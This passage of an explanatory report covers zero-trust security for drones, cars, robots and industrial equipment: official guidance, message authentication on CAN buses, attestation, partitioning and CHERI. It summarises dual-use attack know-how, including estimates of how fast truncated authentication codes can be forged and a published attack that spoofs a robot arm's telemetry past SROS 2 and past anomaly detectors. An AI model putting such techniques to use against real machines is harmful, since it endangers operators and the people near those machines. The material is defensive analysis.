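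It isn't clear whether either document has come out. The public accounts describe only plans, and the Pentagon might restrict detailed guidance about weapons anyway. The Pentagon may not be in a hurry, since Breaking Defense's *DoD floats 2035 as goal for zero trust in weapons systems* reports a possible goal years after the 2027 deadline for office IT. A FedScoop commentary, *How agencies can secure OT without shutting it down*, argues that attackers will look for the exact point where formal enforcement ends, which is plausible but so far only a prediction.

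CISA's joint guide of April 2026 is advice rather than an order, and it leaves more room for compensating controls, measures around a device that make up for what the device can't do. For example, an old controller with no user accounts might sit behind a firewall, a jump host and a monitoring system, and CISA would count that as progress towards zero trust.

The two documents differ on how to connect office and plant systems, even though the Department of War helped write both. The department expects credentialing and threat detection to start locally in each OT environment and eventually connect to its office systems. CISA tells owners not to connect office and plant identity systems directly, because an attacker who steals office credentials could then use them in the plant. An indirect connection might satisfy both, such as a one-way feed to the plant listing employees who have left.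 But a designer who reads only the department's document could easily build the direct connection that CISA warns against.

The NSA's primer left industrial equipment for later, and on 8 October 2026 the agency published an information sheet on zero trust for critical OT. The sheet is mainly for the owners of national security systems, the Department of War's networks and defence contractors, and the announcement included no deadline, MeriTalk reports. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the NSA also considers AI a growing risk, because attackers use it to explore networks and develop exploits faster, and because plants that add AI to their operations give attackers something new to attack.

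Operators who add AI to operational technology already had separate advice. In December 2025 the NSA (2025), CISA, Australia's cyber security centre and others published four principles for its use. Operators should understand the technology and its risks, consider whether a given use in the plant justifies those risks, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a failsafe. The last principle applies most directly to the drone, whose vision model should never be the only thing that keeps it in the air.

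### Trade-offs in an aircraft

Weapon systems have the tightest timing. In late 2024, the US Air Force commissioned the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, to study how zero trust would affect them. Friedman (2025) reported on the study the following October in *Carnegie Mellon research hub considers zero trust implementation needs for weapon systems*. The researchers told AFCEA, in *Academia Assists in Propelling the Zero-Trust Space Forward*, that they took a set of security principles, worked out what each might look like in a weapon system, and recorded the risks and trade-offs.

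Zero-trust rules conflict most clearly with timing requirements. Authentication and encryption take time, and Christopher Alberts, who led the study, says the delay could cause a mission to fail in a system that needs very precise timing. The right amount of checking also changes during a day. Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Researchers Rethink Cybersecurity for Modern Defense* gives the example of controls that protect a plane parked for maintenance but might be too slow or restrictive on a high-speed rescue mission.

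Poor connections force another compromise. Tim Morrow, also of the SEI, told AFCEA that units in the field that depend on Wi-Fi or satellite links will have to accept some of the risk that zero trust would remove in an office. Deciding how much risk to accept requires an understanding of the mission, the system, the threats and the possible trade-offs, and the researchers found that few people can work in all four areas. Their study gives engineers a list of considerations, but engineers still have to use their own judgement to weigh security against performance and safety. Alberts wants to develop a method for doing this.

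### Zones, conduits and the law

The Department of War's announcement of the April guide lists "establishing zones and conduits" among the guide's key focus areas. Both terms come from ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems that is older than most writing on zero trust. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a set of channels between zones. The owner assesses the risk to each zone and sets a target security level, from 1 (protection against accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against well-resourced attackers with specialist skills). Firewalls and gateways on the conduits enforce the boundaries between zones.

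Equipment inside a zone often communicates freely, so a zone can resemble the airport departure area that Rose and colleagues want to shrink. But from level 2 upwards, the standard requires devices and programs to identify themselves, so being in the zone isn't enough to be trusted. The standard is also more explicit than the NIST tenets about physical danger. Security measures must not interfere with essential functions such as a safety shutdown, and those functions must keep working even if the device that guards the zone fails and blocks all traffic.

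For vehicles and consumer equipment, the main rules are newer:

| Rule | Covers | Main requirements | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cars, vans, trucks and buses in countries that apply it | A certified security management system; evidence for each vehicle type that the maker has assessed and reduced the risks; monitoring for attacks | In force January 2021; in the EU, new types from July 2022 and all new vehicles from July 2024 |
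| ISO/SAE 21434 | Electronic systems in road vehicles | Threat analysis and security work from first concept to disposal; no particular technology | Published August 2021; voluntary |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, but not type-approved vehicles, certified aircraft or defence-only products | Protection against unauthorised access; security updates; reports of exploited weaknesses | In force December 2024; reporting from 11 September 2026; other main duties from 11 December 2027 |

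None of the three requires zero trust by name, but some of their contents come close. An annex to Regulation 155 lists countermeasures that carmakers must consider, including having the vehicle verify the authenticity and integrity of the messages it receives. The cars that Koscher and colleagues tested in 2010 could not do this. Carmakers commonly follow ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they meet the regulation. The United States doesn't apply Regulation 155, so cars built only for that market needn't comply.

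These rules mostly bind manufacturers, while the US guidance mostly addresses owners. This matters because a manufacturer can build in a key store or gateway cheaply, but an owner usually can't add one cheaply after buying the machine. The survey drone probably falls under the Cyber Resilience Act if it is small enough to need no aviation certificate. Its maker would then have to provide security updates for as long as buyers can expect to use the drone, normally at least five years.

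### Is it only a new name?

An experienced plant engineer could find little of this new. CISA says that OT networks have relied on segmentation for decades. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out least privilege and "complete mediation", the rule that a system must check every access to every object. When official guidance accepts a firewall, a jump host and a locked door as compensating controls, a plant that follows it may be hard to distinguish from a well-run plant of twenty years ago. Vendors also have an interest in selling existing products under a fashionable name.

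Supporters answer that plants usually set up segmentation once and then drift away from it. Somebody bridges an air gap (a complete separation from other networks) with a USB stick, or adds a firewall rule for a contractor and forgets to remove it. CISA therefore wants owners to treat segmentation as a policy that they keep enforcing and checking. The Department of War similarly warns that owners of isolated systems may feel safe enough to neglect what happens inside them. Two cases from the previous section support this. At the Saudi plant, the safety workstation was reachable when it should not have been, and in the Booz Allen laboratory, one gateway had standing access to 14 devices.

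Those cases don't settle the matter, because good segmentation would have prevented both problems without any new label. Comparing how far intruders get in similar, well-segmented plants with and without continuous checks would be more informative, but the official guidance argues mainly from principle. The label has a practical effect inside the Department of War, where owners now have to carry out 84 activities or explain in writing why one doesn't apply. Some owners probably wouldn't have done that work for segmentation alone.

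Zero trust probably adds most between plant zones, where vendors come and go, credentials leak and last year's firewall rules may no longer match the plant. It adds less between the devices on one machine, because the builder can fix their permitted messages in advance, though evidence of which software each device is running would still be new for many machines. Between programs on a single chip, zero trust seems to add little to least privilege beyond the assumption that one of the programs is already hostile.

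## Can devices and messages be verified fast enough for a control loop?

The survey drone's builder allows only the mission computer to request waypoints. To enforce this rule, the flight controller must recognise a genuine request in time to act on it. The cryptography is probably fast enough for most control loops, because the slowest steps happen at start-up, while the drone is still on the ground. But a compromised mission computer can still send false messages with valid credentials.

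Three claims about a message are easy to confuse: that a particular device sent it, that the device is running approved software, and that the message is true. An infected mission computer passes a check on the sender because it did send the message, even though its software is compromised. A GPS receiver running approved software passes both the sender and software checks, even when counterfeit signals make its messages false.

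### From power-on to the first waypoint

A device proves its identity by using a secret key that no other device has. In the factory, the builder gives the mission computer a private key, held in a chip that can calculate with the key but won't release it. The flight controller gets the matching public key, which can check the mission computer's signatures but can't produce them. On each flight, the two computers then go through five steps:

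1. The mission computer starts with a small program in permanent memory. This program checks the builder's signature on the next program before running it, and that one checks the next. If a signature is wrong, start-up stops. Engineers call this secure boot.
2. As each program loads, the computer stores a fingerprint of it in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. Changing one bit of the program would change the fingerprint, and software can't erase the record without a restart.
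3. The flight controller sends a random number. The TPM signs this number together with the fingerprints, and the flight controller compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. This is attestation, and the random number shows that the report isn't an old recording.
4. The two computers agree on a shared key for this flight.
5. The mission computer adds a counter and a message authentication code to every waypoint request. It calculates the code from the request, the counter and the shared key. The flight controller repeats the calculation, and accepts the request only if the codes match and the counter has gone up.

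Secure boot prevents the mission computer from running bad software, while attestation gives the flight controller evidence to run its own check. The counter prevents replays. Without it, an attacker could record a valid request to fly to the northern corner and resend it ten minutes later, and the code would still match.

Only the fifth step repeats during flight. A loop that runs 400 times a second has 2.5 milliseconds per cycle, and a small processor can usually calculate an authentication code for a short message in well under a millisecond. Signatures take much longer, so designers tend to use them only at start-up and for rare commands.

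With a shared key, any device that can check a code can also create one. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), a standard from a partnership of carmakers and suppliers, describes a sender sharing one key with all its receivers. An attacker who takes over one of those receivers can pose as the sender. The drone has few enough parts that the builder can give each pair its own key.

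### Guessing a code on a car's network

A classic CAN frame, the unit in which a car's CAN bus carries data, holds at most 8 bytes. One of AUTOSAR's standard settings uses 3 of them for a 24-bit authentication code and 1 for the last 8 bits of the counter, leaving 4 for data. The sender calculates a longer code from the full counter but transmits only the first 24 bits. The receiver fills in the rest of the counter from its own copy.

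Suppose an attacker can send frames on the bus but doesn't have the key. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible codes, so a blind guess succeeds once in 16.8 million tries. At 100 tries a second, the average wait for one success is

2²⁴ / 100 ≈ 168,000 seconds ≈ 47 hours

This assumes that every guess is independent, that the receiver checks each frame once, and that nobody reacts to millions of failures. The average also hides a lot of luck, since the attacker has an even chance of succeeding within about 32 hours. Other assumptions give very different answers:

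| Situation | Average time to one forgery |
|---|---|
| 24-bit code, 100 tries a second | 47 hours |
| The same, but the attacker has silenced the real sender | 23 hours |
| The same as the first row, but the receiver tests each frame against four counter values | 12 hours |
| 24-bit code, about 4,000 tries a second | 70 minutes |
| 24-bit code, one try a second | 194 days |
| 28-bit code, 100 tries a second | 31 days |
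| 64-bit code, 100 tries a second | 5.8 billion years |

Silencing the real sender helps an attacker because it stops the counter from advancing, so the attacker can repeat one message and rule out each authentication code that fails. The AUTOSAR standard lets receivers test several counter values in case they have missed messages, but this gives a forger several chances per frame. An attack that sent about 4,000 frames a second would fill a typical 500-kilobit-per-second bus and crowd out the car's normal messages, so somebody would notice.

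Rate limiting stretches the 47 hours to months, but it's awkward on a CAN bus because a frame doesn't identify its sender. A receiver that ignores a message type for a second after each failure also ignores the genuine sender, so an attacker could block brake messages by sending junk. Raising an alarm after a few hundred failures is safer, because that many should be rare in normal use.

A successful guess also gets only one message accepted. A genuine command would replace a false thrust command within a few milliseconds, so the drone would barely move, but a single false order to switch off the motors could bring it down. AUTOSAR lets designers set the code length for each type of message, so they can use longer codes for more dangerous commands.

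NIST (2024) recommends at least 64 bits for codes of this kind and has asked for comments on whether to require a minimum length. A 64-bit code would fill a whole classic CAN frame and leave no room for the message. AUTOSAR allows the sender to put the code in a separate frame, which doubles the traffic, and CAN FD, a newer version of the bus, carries up to 64 bytes per frame. AUTOSAR's CAN-specific setting uses a 28-bit code and 4 bits of the counter. The 28-bit code is harder to guess, but with so few counter bits, a receiver that misses more than a few messages can lose track of the count.

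### What the checks cost

Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), a non-profit laboratory in Texas, tested a zero-trust design on a simulated car in 2023 and 2024. The car's gateway distributed keys, divided the network into segments and monitored traffic. The other controllers used secure boot to protect their software and checked a code on each message. *Towards Deployment of a Zero-Trust Architecture (ZTA) for Automated Vehicles (AV)* (Murray, Lathrop and Mikulski, 2023) outlines a similar design but describes it as only partly implemented.

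SwRI's system detected every malicious message, and no controller accepted one. It was worse at telling attacks apart, and mislabelled every replay attack of one type. Blocking an attack doesn't depend on its label, but a wrong label could mislead the people responding.

The timing results depended on the hardware. On a network of Raspberry Pis, small computers that are cheap but fairly powerful, distributing the keys at start-up took 0.212 seconds. On automotive-grade controllers it took 1.933 seconds, missing the one-second target. SwRI concluded that such controllers need a hardware security module, a chip that stores keys and speeds up cryptography. But *A Zero Trust Architecture for Automotive Networks* (Shipman, Millwater and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the same project, reports that the design met all its targets, including the one for start-up. The slower figure deserves more weight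 because it comes from hardware like that in real cars.

For control, the delay added to each message matters more than a two-second wait before the loop starts, which might annoy a driver but can't destabilise the loop. SwRI lists slow creation and checking of codes among its obstacles, but its project summary doesn't say how long either takes.

In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) tested one small wheeled robot, which received 50 speed commands a second over Wi-Fi. Checking the robot's TPM added 0.314 seconds at start-up. They avoided cryptography for the commands because they considered it too slow for small computers, but they didn't measure its speed.

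The controller instead added a timing watermark by randomly varying the gaps between commands, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. An attacker who intercepts and alters commands before passing them on will probably disturb this pattern. To detect disturbances, the robot calculated the kurtosis of the last 250 gaps, which is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and the robot raised an alarm if the value fell below 2.0 or rose above 4.5.

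The watermark detected all 20 attacks, although ordinary measurements of delay variation and packet loss had shown nothing unusual. It raised one false alarm in 20 clean runs. With samples this small, a detector that misses one attack in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time.

The watermark has bigger problems on the drone. The detector checks only the overall shape of the timing, so an attacker who knows the method could add similar random delays. Collecting 250 commands takes five seconds, in which a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 50 metres. The added variation is also as large as the normal gap between commands, which would interfere with a fast flight loop. Gonzales and colleagues leave drones to future work. For now, the watermark looks most useful as an extra alarm on slow robots that can't run message codes.

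None of these checks keeps a communication link open. When the researchers flooded the robot's Wi-Fi with fake disconnection messages, it lost contact immediately and veered off its path. A separate monitor detected the attack but could only raise an alert.

### Why an expired certificate need not stop a pump

A certificate, which vouches that a public key belongs to a particular device, normally has an expiry date. CISA cites expiry as a reason to prefer signatures to full encryption in industrial equipment. If a certificate expires, two devices may be unable to set up an encrypted connection, so the receiver gets nothing it can read. A signed but unencrypted message stays readable, so a pump can keep running while staff renew the certificate.

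This works only if the receiver will act on a message whose certificate has expired, so the builder has to choose in advance how it should respond to each type of command. If the operator orders the drone to land, obeying and raising an alarm seems reasonable. New software can wait until somebody renews the certificate.

However, signatures don't suit every message. AUTOSAR notes that a receiver needs the complete signature, so a sender can't shorten it the way it can shorten a message authentication code (MAC). A common type of signature is 64 bytes long and would fill eight classic CAN frames by itself. MACs fit classic CAN better, and they also leave the data readable.

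Owners leave secure protocols switched off partly because of compatibility problems with old equipment. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* also describes fear of outages as a major obstacle, along with cost.

### Stolen keys and changed software

A TPM's fingerprints describe the software as it was when it loaded. An attacker could use a bug in the drone's camera software to take over the running program in mid-flight. The program's file would stay the same, so a new attestation report would repeat the good fingerprints from start-up. Scanning the program's memory during flight might reveal the change, but it would use processor time and could miss an attack between scans. For a learned vision model, even a correct fingerprint shows little more than that the builder approved the file.

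Key storage has a similar weakness. A key in a TPM is much harder to copy than the keys in the Unitree robots' software. But an attacker who controls the mission computer may not need a copy, because they can use the TPM to sign false messages. The TPM still limits how long this can continue, because the attacker can't use the key after losing control of the computer.

When a key is stolen, every device that trusts it must be notified. Yousseef, Satam and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Trust-based Decentralized Identity Management System for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that today's lists of withdrawn certificates use too much bandwidth and reach moving cars too slowly. They propose keeping identities on a ledger shared among approved computers. In simulation, their system added less than 0.06 seconds of delay, but on a highway with 300 vehicles per kilometre it reduced the message delivery rate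 by 29%. They call the overhead minimal, which seems generous because losing a brake warning is worse than receiving it 0.06 seconds late.

### The robot arm that reported the wrong movements

Many robots run on ROS 2, open-source software in which programs publish messages on named topics and other programs subscribe to them. By default, it neither encrypts the messages nor checks who sent them, as Gonzales and colleagues point out, so anyone on the same network can read or forge a speed command. An optional extension, Secure ROS 2 (SROS 2), adds certificates, access rules and encryption.

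*Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that bypasses SROS 2 without breaking its cryptography. Linux lets a user choose a code library for a program to load before all others. The attack uses this feature to replace the function that ROS 2 programs call to publish a message. The replacement alters the message and passes it to the real function, so SROS 2 encrypts and authenticates the false data as usual. The attack needs no administrator rights and leaves the official ROS 2 files unchanged.

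The attack needs a way onto the robot's computer. Shen and colleagues assume that the owner installs a tampered package, and they examined data on 4,429 ready-made software bundles for ROS to see how plausible this is. About 10% of the downloads, or 7.6 million, were of bundles from outside the major verified publishers. This is a possible route for an attack, but they didn't find any of those bundles to be malicious. They also cite a 2025 demonstration of a supply-chain attack that stole the key files from an SROS 2 system.

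The test used a real Franka robot arm programmed to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. A simulator on the attacker's computer did the same job with a virtual arm while the attacker steered the real arm from a keyboard. The malicious library replaced the real arm's telemetry (its reported position, speed and torque) with readings from the virtual arm, so the operator's screen showed a normal job whatever the real arm was doing. The attack succeeded in all 100 runs with SROS 2 and all 100 without it.

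Raw simulated readings are easy to spot because a virtual arm holds unnaturally still. The researchers therefore added slight vibration, slow drift and small friction jumps to the simulated motion, and coupled the joints so that they shook together as they would on a real arm. They then calculated all the readings from this one motion to keep them consistent. To see how much this helped, they built four detectors and ran the attack 100 times against each:

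| What the detector looks for | Raw simulation evades it | Full method evades it |
|---|---|---|
| Readings outside the normal range | 97% | 98% |
| Speeds that don't match the change in position | 11% | 100% |
| Jitter that isn't related across joints | 5% | 95% |
| Patterns over time that differ from the real arm's | 13% | 87% |

Three of the detectors worked well against a crude forgery but badly against a careful one. Using all four together wouldn't have helped much. At these rates, the combination would catch at least 13% of the attacks, the best detector's rate alone, and at most 20%, the sum of the four rates. Shen and colleagues don't report how often the detectors raise false alarms. Better ways to detect false readings generally need another source of information about the machine.

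The attack would also have been hard to detect from timing. It delayed messages by less than 3 milliseconds, compared with 33 milliseconds between readings, and lost none. The paper gives the variation in delay as about 2, 3 or 4 milliseconds in different places, but even the largest figure is small.

The result comes from one arm doing one task, and the operator had no independent view of it. Shen and colleagues forged camera pictures of the finished job but considered forging several live video streams impractical. A separate camera pointed at the arm would probably have exposed the attack. The survey drone has a partial safeguard of this kind, because its flight controller reports its position to the operator without going through the mission computer. The same attack on the mission computer could falsify the survey and request the wrong waypoints, but it couldn't hide where the drone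 had flown.

Checking the sender didn't help, because the messages did come from the robot. Attestation of the official ROS 2 files would have found nothing wrong. Checking every library in use might have caught the malicious one, unless the owner had unknowingly approved it as part of the package.

The ROS 2 developers have acknowledged the problem and discussed it at a project meeting. Shen and colleagues suggest having a secure chip sign each reading, together with a counter, when the sensor takes it. Malicious software on the main computer could then withhold readings but couldn't alter or replay them. They didn't test this, and it would require sensors with their own protected keys. Signing also can't correct a reading that was wrong from the start, such as a GPS position based on counterfeit signals.

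Signing at the sensor also doesn't stop the tampered package from sending commands to the arm. The package could send them because it ran in the same environment as the robot's control software, with the same privileges. The builder could have prevented this by running the package in a separate partition with no channel to the arm, even without knowing it was malicious.

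## How does partitioning contain a compromised component?

If the tampered package had run in its own partition, it would have had only the memory, processor time and channels that the builder gave it. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the processor have to enforce those limits.

### Rushby's separate boxes

The idea goes back to Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981). At the time, secure computers usually relied on a core program that enforced one rule everywhere, such as "no information may flow from a more secret place to a less secret one". But ordinary work required exceptions. For example, a printer-queue program had to read files at every level of secrecy and then delete them, and deleting a less secret file counted as a forbidden flow. Designers exempted such programs from the rule but had no good way to prove them safe.

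Rushby suggested designing a secure system as if each function ran on its own computer in its own box, with wires only between functions that need to communicate. In his example, the system encrypts traffic between a computer and a network. One box faces the computer, another faces the network, and an encryption unit sits between them. The network has to read the message headers, so a second wire carries those around the encryption unit. A small program on that wire, called the censor, checks that whatever passes looks like a header and not like part of a secret document. The software in the box facing the computer can then be large and full of bugs, because it can send data to the network only through the encryption unit or the censor.

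A separation kernel makes one processor behave like separate computers joined by wires, so that a program can't tell whether it has a computer to itself. To look for hidden channels, Rushby proposed cutting every permitted channel on paper and then proving that the programs are completely isolated. The kernel he described, built at a British government laboratory, took only about 5,000 words of memory, partly because it left out two things that a drone needs: letting devices write directly to memory, and taking the processor from a program that hasn't given it up.

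Defence researchers and companies later developed these ideas into an approach called Multiple Independent Levels of Security (MILS). A MILS computer has a separate partition for each level of secrecy and small guard programs between them, so evaluators can examine the kernel, the guards and the applications separately. Rushby (1984) had already proposed a similar layered design, with separation at the bottom, in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*. Aircraft makers wanted separation for safety. Richards, of the avionics company Rockwell Collins, notes that safety and security overlap because separation kernels also let software of different levels of importance share a processor.

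### Memory and devices

The processor in the drone's mission computer has a memory management unit (MMU), a circuit that checks every memory access by the camera software, vision model and waypoint planner. For each program, the kernel fills in a table of the memory blocks the program may read, write or execute, and it changes tables whenever it switches programs. If the camera software tries to write to the planner's memory, the MMU blocks the attempt and returns control to the kernel, which can restart the camera software. Many microcontrollers have only a simpler memory protection unit, which handles a small number of regions.

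Only the kernel may change the tables, so it belongs to the trusted computing base. Jaenicke's *Applying zero trust principles to embedded systems* gives a separation kernel four jobs: keeping each partition's data private, stopping faults from spreading, allowing only approved flows of information, and wiping shared resources before another partition uses them. The kernel reads the approved flows from a fixed file at start-up, and programs can't request more. Networking and file storage run in their own partitions, so a bug in either doesn't give an attacker control of the kernel.

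A hypervisor gives each partition a simulated computer that can run a whole operating system such as Linux. That would suit the vision model, whose software probably needs Linux. Many hypervisors add the simulation code to the trusted core, which makes the core harder to check. Jaenicke prefers to keep that code outside the core. His employer sells a separation kernel, but a smaller core is still easier to check.

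The MMU checks only the processor's own memory accesses. Cameras usually copy their images into memory themselves, using direct memory access (DMA). A compromised camera, or camera software that gives it the wrong address, could therefore overwrite the planner or even the kernel. This is why Rushby's example kernel banned DMA. Many newer chips include an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which checks memory accesses by devices as the MMU checks those by programs. The drone's kernel would set the IOMMU to let the camera write only to one image buffer. On a chip without an IOMMU, the builder can give the camera its own small processor, or accept that the camera and its software are part of the trusted computing base.

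### Capabilities

An MMU typically works in blocks of 4,096 bytes, and code inside a partition can use any address the partition owns. One bug in an image decoder can therefore expose the whole camera partition. Capabilities allow much finer divisions. In a processor with CHERI, a design developed at the University of Cambridge and SRI International, programs refer to memory through capabilities instead of plain addresses. According to the draft specification from RISC-V International (2024), the body that maintains the RISC-V processor standard, each capability holds an address, permissions, a lower bound called the base and an upper bound called the top. The processor allows access to address A only if

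base ≤ A < top

and the permissions cover the operation. Suppose the decoder receives a read-only capability for a 64-byte message at address 1,000. It can read bytes 1,000 to 1,063, but an attempt to read byte 1,064 stops with an error. The decoder can make a narrower capability from the one it has, but never a wider one. A hidden tag marks each valid capability, and the hardware clears the tag if a program overwrites any part of the capability with ordinary data, so an attacker can't forge one by writing the right numbers into memory.

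At start-up, some software holds a capability for all of memory and derives every other capability from it, so that software must be trustworthy. CHERI also doesn't block harmful actions that a capability permits, so a compromised planner with a capability for the waypoint channel can still send harmful waypoints.

CHERI hardware is only starting to reach the market. Arm's Morello computers were prototypes for evaluation. CHERIoT is a version of CHERI for small devices, and CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first silicon for it, a chip that runs at up to 250 MHz. A co-founder of the chip's maker, SCI Semiconductor, wrote the announcement. Tech.eu's *SCI Semiconductor raises £5M to ramp up production of memory-safe chips* (2026) reports that by September the company had orders worth over £2 million and had raised £5 million to increase production.

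Larger processors are further behind. *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (CHERI Alliance, 2026) found that most adoption was still at the stage of evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. *CHERI Adoption Study* (Finney, 2026) ranked the supply of chips, including chips that can run Linux, as the main obstacle. RISC-V International was still working on the CHERI standard in 2026, according to the CHERI Research Centre at Cambridge. Software is moving faster. For example, Wind River is adapting its VxWorks real-time operating system and its hypervisor to CHERI on RISC-V, according to *Wind River Joins the CHERI Alliance* (Oliver, 2026). The drone's flight controller might use a CHERI microcontroller within a few years, but its mission computer will probably have to rely on an MMU and an IOMMU for longer.

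### Fixed time slots

Memory protection doesn't stop a program from using up the processor's time. Suppose a cheaper drone runs flight control and the mission software on one processor. Flight control has to run every 2.5 milliseconds and usually needs 0.4 milliseconds each time. An ordinary scheduler gives each waiting program 1 millisecond in turn. With one mission program, flight control waits about 1 millisecond and meets its deadline.

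Now a bug, or an attacker, makes the mission program start 240 copies of itself, so flight control gets a turn only about every 0.24 seconds. In the toy model of the drone's tilt, the controller turns the drone back at a rate of k times the error e, with k = 10 per second. Here it sets that rate once and can't change it until its next turn, T = 0.24 seconds later. By then the error has become

e − kT·e = (1 − 2.4)·e = −1.4·e

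An error of 5° becomes 7° in the opposite direction, then about 10°, then about 14°, and passes 70° in under two seconds. No program has touched another's memory, and every thrust command came from the real flight controller.

Fixed time slots prevent the mission software from taking flight control's processor time. The kernel divides each 2.5-millisecond cycle into 0.7 milliseconds for flight control, 1.7 for the mission software and 0.1 for switching between them. When a slot ends, a hardware timer interrupts whatever is running and returns control to the kernel. The 240 copies have to share the mission software's 1.7 milliseconds, so flight control still runs on time. Under ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft computers that run several functions, the engineers who assemble the system fix a repeating schedule in advance, and each partition runs only in its own slots.

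Giving flight control the highest priority is a common choice and would also solve the problem in this example. But priorities fail if the runaway program also has a high priority, as a radio driver might. They can also fail when an urgent program has to wait for a resource that a less urgent one holds. On NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander in 1997, a low-priority weather task held a lock that a high-priority task needed. Other tasks kept the weather task from finishing, and the computer repeatedly restarted itself.

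### Gateways and one-way links

Wiring between separate computers can enforce some of the same limits on communication as the kernel. A one-way link protects only the sender. If the flight controller reports its position to the mission computer over a one-way wire, the mission computer can't use that wire to attack the flight controller. A one-way wire from the GPS receiver wouldn't protect the flight controller, because the receiver could still send it a false position.

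Waypoint requests have to travel towards the flight controller, so their channel needs a gateway. This can be a small program in its own partition on the flight controller. It accepts only 12-byte requests containing three numbers (latitude, longitude and height), passes on at most one per second, and discards everything else. The fixed length keeps the program short, which makes bugs less likely. Rushby's censor did a similar job. He also describes the ACCAT Guard, which sat between a secret system and a less secret one and showed every outgoing message to a security officer for approval. A drone can't wait for a person to approve each request, so its gateway has to rely on simple rules.

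### Counting the routes to the motors

The access matrix below shows the badly built drone, whose seven parts all share one wire. Rows are senders and columns are receivers. The survey requires only the connections marked "needed", but the shared wire also allows those marked "extra".

| Sender | GPS | Inertial | Camera | Radio | Mission | Flight | Motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS receiver | – | extra | extra | extra | extra | needed | extra |
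| Inertial sensors | extra | – | extra | extra | extra | needed | extra |
| Camera | extra | extra | – | extra | needed | extra | extra |
| Radio | extra | extra | extra | – | needed | needed | extra |
| Mission computer | extra | extra | needed | needed | – | needed | extra |
| Flight controller | extra | extra | extra | needed | needed | – | needed |
| Motors | extra | extra | extra | extra | extra | extra | – |

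The last column has six entries, so all six other parts can command the motors directly. The builder now replaces the shared wire with separate links and allows only the 11 connections marked "needed".

| Count | Shared wire | Partitioned |
|---|---|---|
| One-way connections | 42 | 11 |
| Parts that can command the motors directly | 6 | 1 |
| Parts that can reach the motors only through others | 0 | 5 |
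| Connections out of the mission computer | 6 | 3 |

After partitioning, an attacker who has hacked the camera, for example, can no longer switch off the motors with one message. The attacker would first have to break into other parts, or fool the vision model into choosing a bad waypoint. Counting routes to the motors would not show this benefit, because all six parts still have one. The GPS receiver, inertial sensors, radio and mission computer each send data to the flight controller, and the camera sends images to the mission computer.

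### An attacker on the mission computer

If an attacker controls the whole mission computer, including its kernel, the partitions inside it no longer restrict the attacker, who can use all three of the computer's outgoing channels.

The attacker can use the camera channel to ruin the photographs, and the radio channel to send false survey results or malformed data meant to take over the radio. A hijacked radio could block the operator's order to land, but it couldn't forge one if the ground station and the flight controller share a key that the radio doesn't have.

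The attacker might first send a malformed request through the channel to the flight controller to exploit a bug in the gateway. If that works, the attacker gains little, because the gateway's partition can only pass waypoints to the flight-control program. The attacker could bypass the limit of one request per second but still couldn't access the motors. Flooding the gateway with requests doesn't help much either, because the gateway runs in its own time slot and can't take time from flight control.

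Well-formed requests are harder to stop. Suppose a survey area measures 300 by 400 metres and has a radio mast in the middle. Two opposite corners are valid waypoints, but the straight line between them goes through the mast. The attacker could also send the drone back and forth along a clear 400-metre edge. At 10 metres a second, each trip takes 40 seconds, so a 20-minute battery would run out after about 30 trips, and the drone would come down wherever it was. Preventing either attack requires checking what a command would do physically, which partitioning doesn't do.

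Partitions inside the mission computer would have helped if the attacker had taken over only the camera software, because the camera partition has no waypoint channel. The attacker could still feed the vision model false images, so the builder would have to judge how much damage the model's errors could do.

### What partitions cost

Fixed slots waste processor time. The flight controller usually needs 0.4 milliseconds, but the schedule reserves 0.7 in case it needs more. Together with the switching time, this leaves the mission software 1.7 milliseconds per cycle instead of 2.1, so the vision model processes about a fifth fewer images. An urgent message that arrives just after flight control's slot also has to wait 1.8 milliseconds for the next slot.

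A compiler can also isolate code by adding checks to its memory accesses. Phoronix's *LLVM Merges x86 LFI "Lightweight Fault Isolation" Target For In-Process Sandboxing* quotes the developers of one such method, who measured a slowdown of about 7% on a 64-bit Arm processor, or 2% when they checked only writes. Checking only writes stops the isolated code from changing the planner's memory but not from reading it, which may be a good tradeoff on a drone.

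Partitions need more memory too, because each one reserves enough for its worst case and may carry its own copy of networking or file software. CHERI doubles the size of every stored address and needs a larger processor core. *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex* (2025) reports that ordinary memory protection increases the area of Ibex, a small open-source core, by 42%, while CHERIoT increases it by 57%. Choosing CHERIoT over ordinary memory protection therefore makes the core about 11% larger.

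The engineering work may cost more than the hardware. Engineers have to list every channel, measure how long each program can take, and repeat the timing work when a program changes. CHERIoT accepts existing C source because, as one of its developers said in a talk published by InfoQ, embedded programmers readily recompile their code but won't rewrite it. Engineers still have to work out how to divide that code into sensible compartments.

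Reusable designs could reduce the work. In *Zero Trust Architecture Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hasan, Amundson and Hardin (2023) built a library of zero-trust components for a modelling language and applied it to a surveillance drone. They say the resulting design resists a variety of attacks, but their claim covers only a model of the drone.

### Parts that every partition shares

Partitions on one machine always share something, so Jaenicke overstates the isolation by writing that a separation kernel prevents any action or fault in one partition from affecting any other part of the system.

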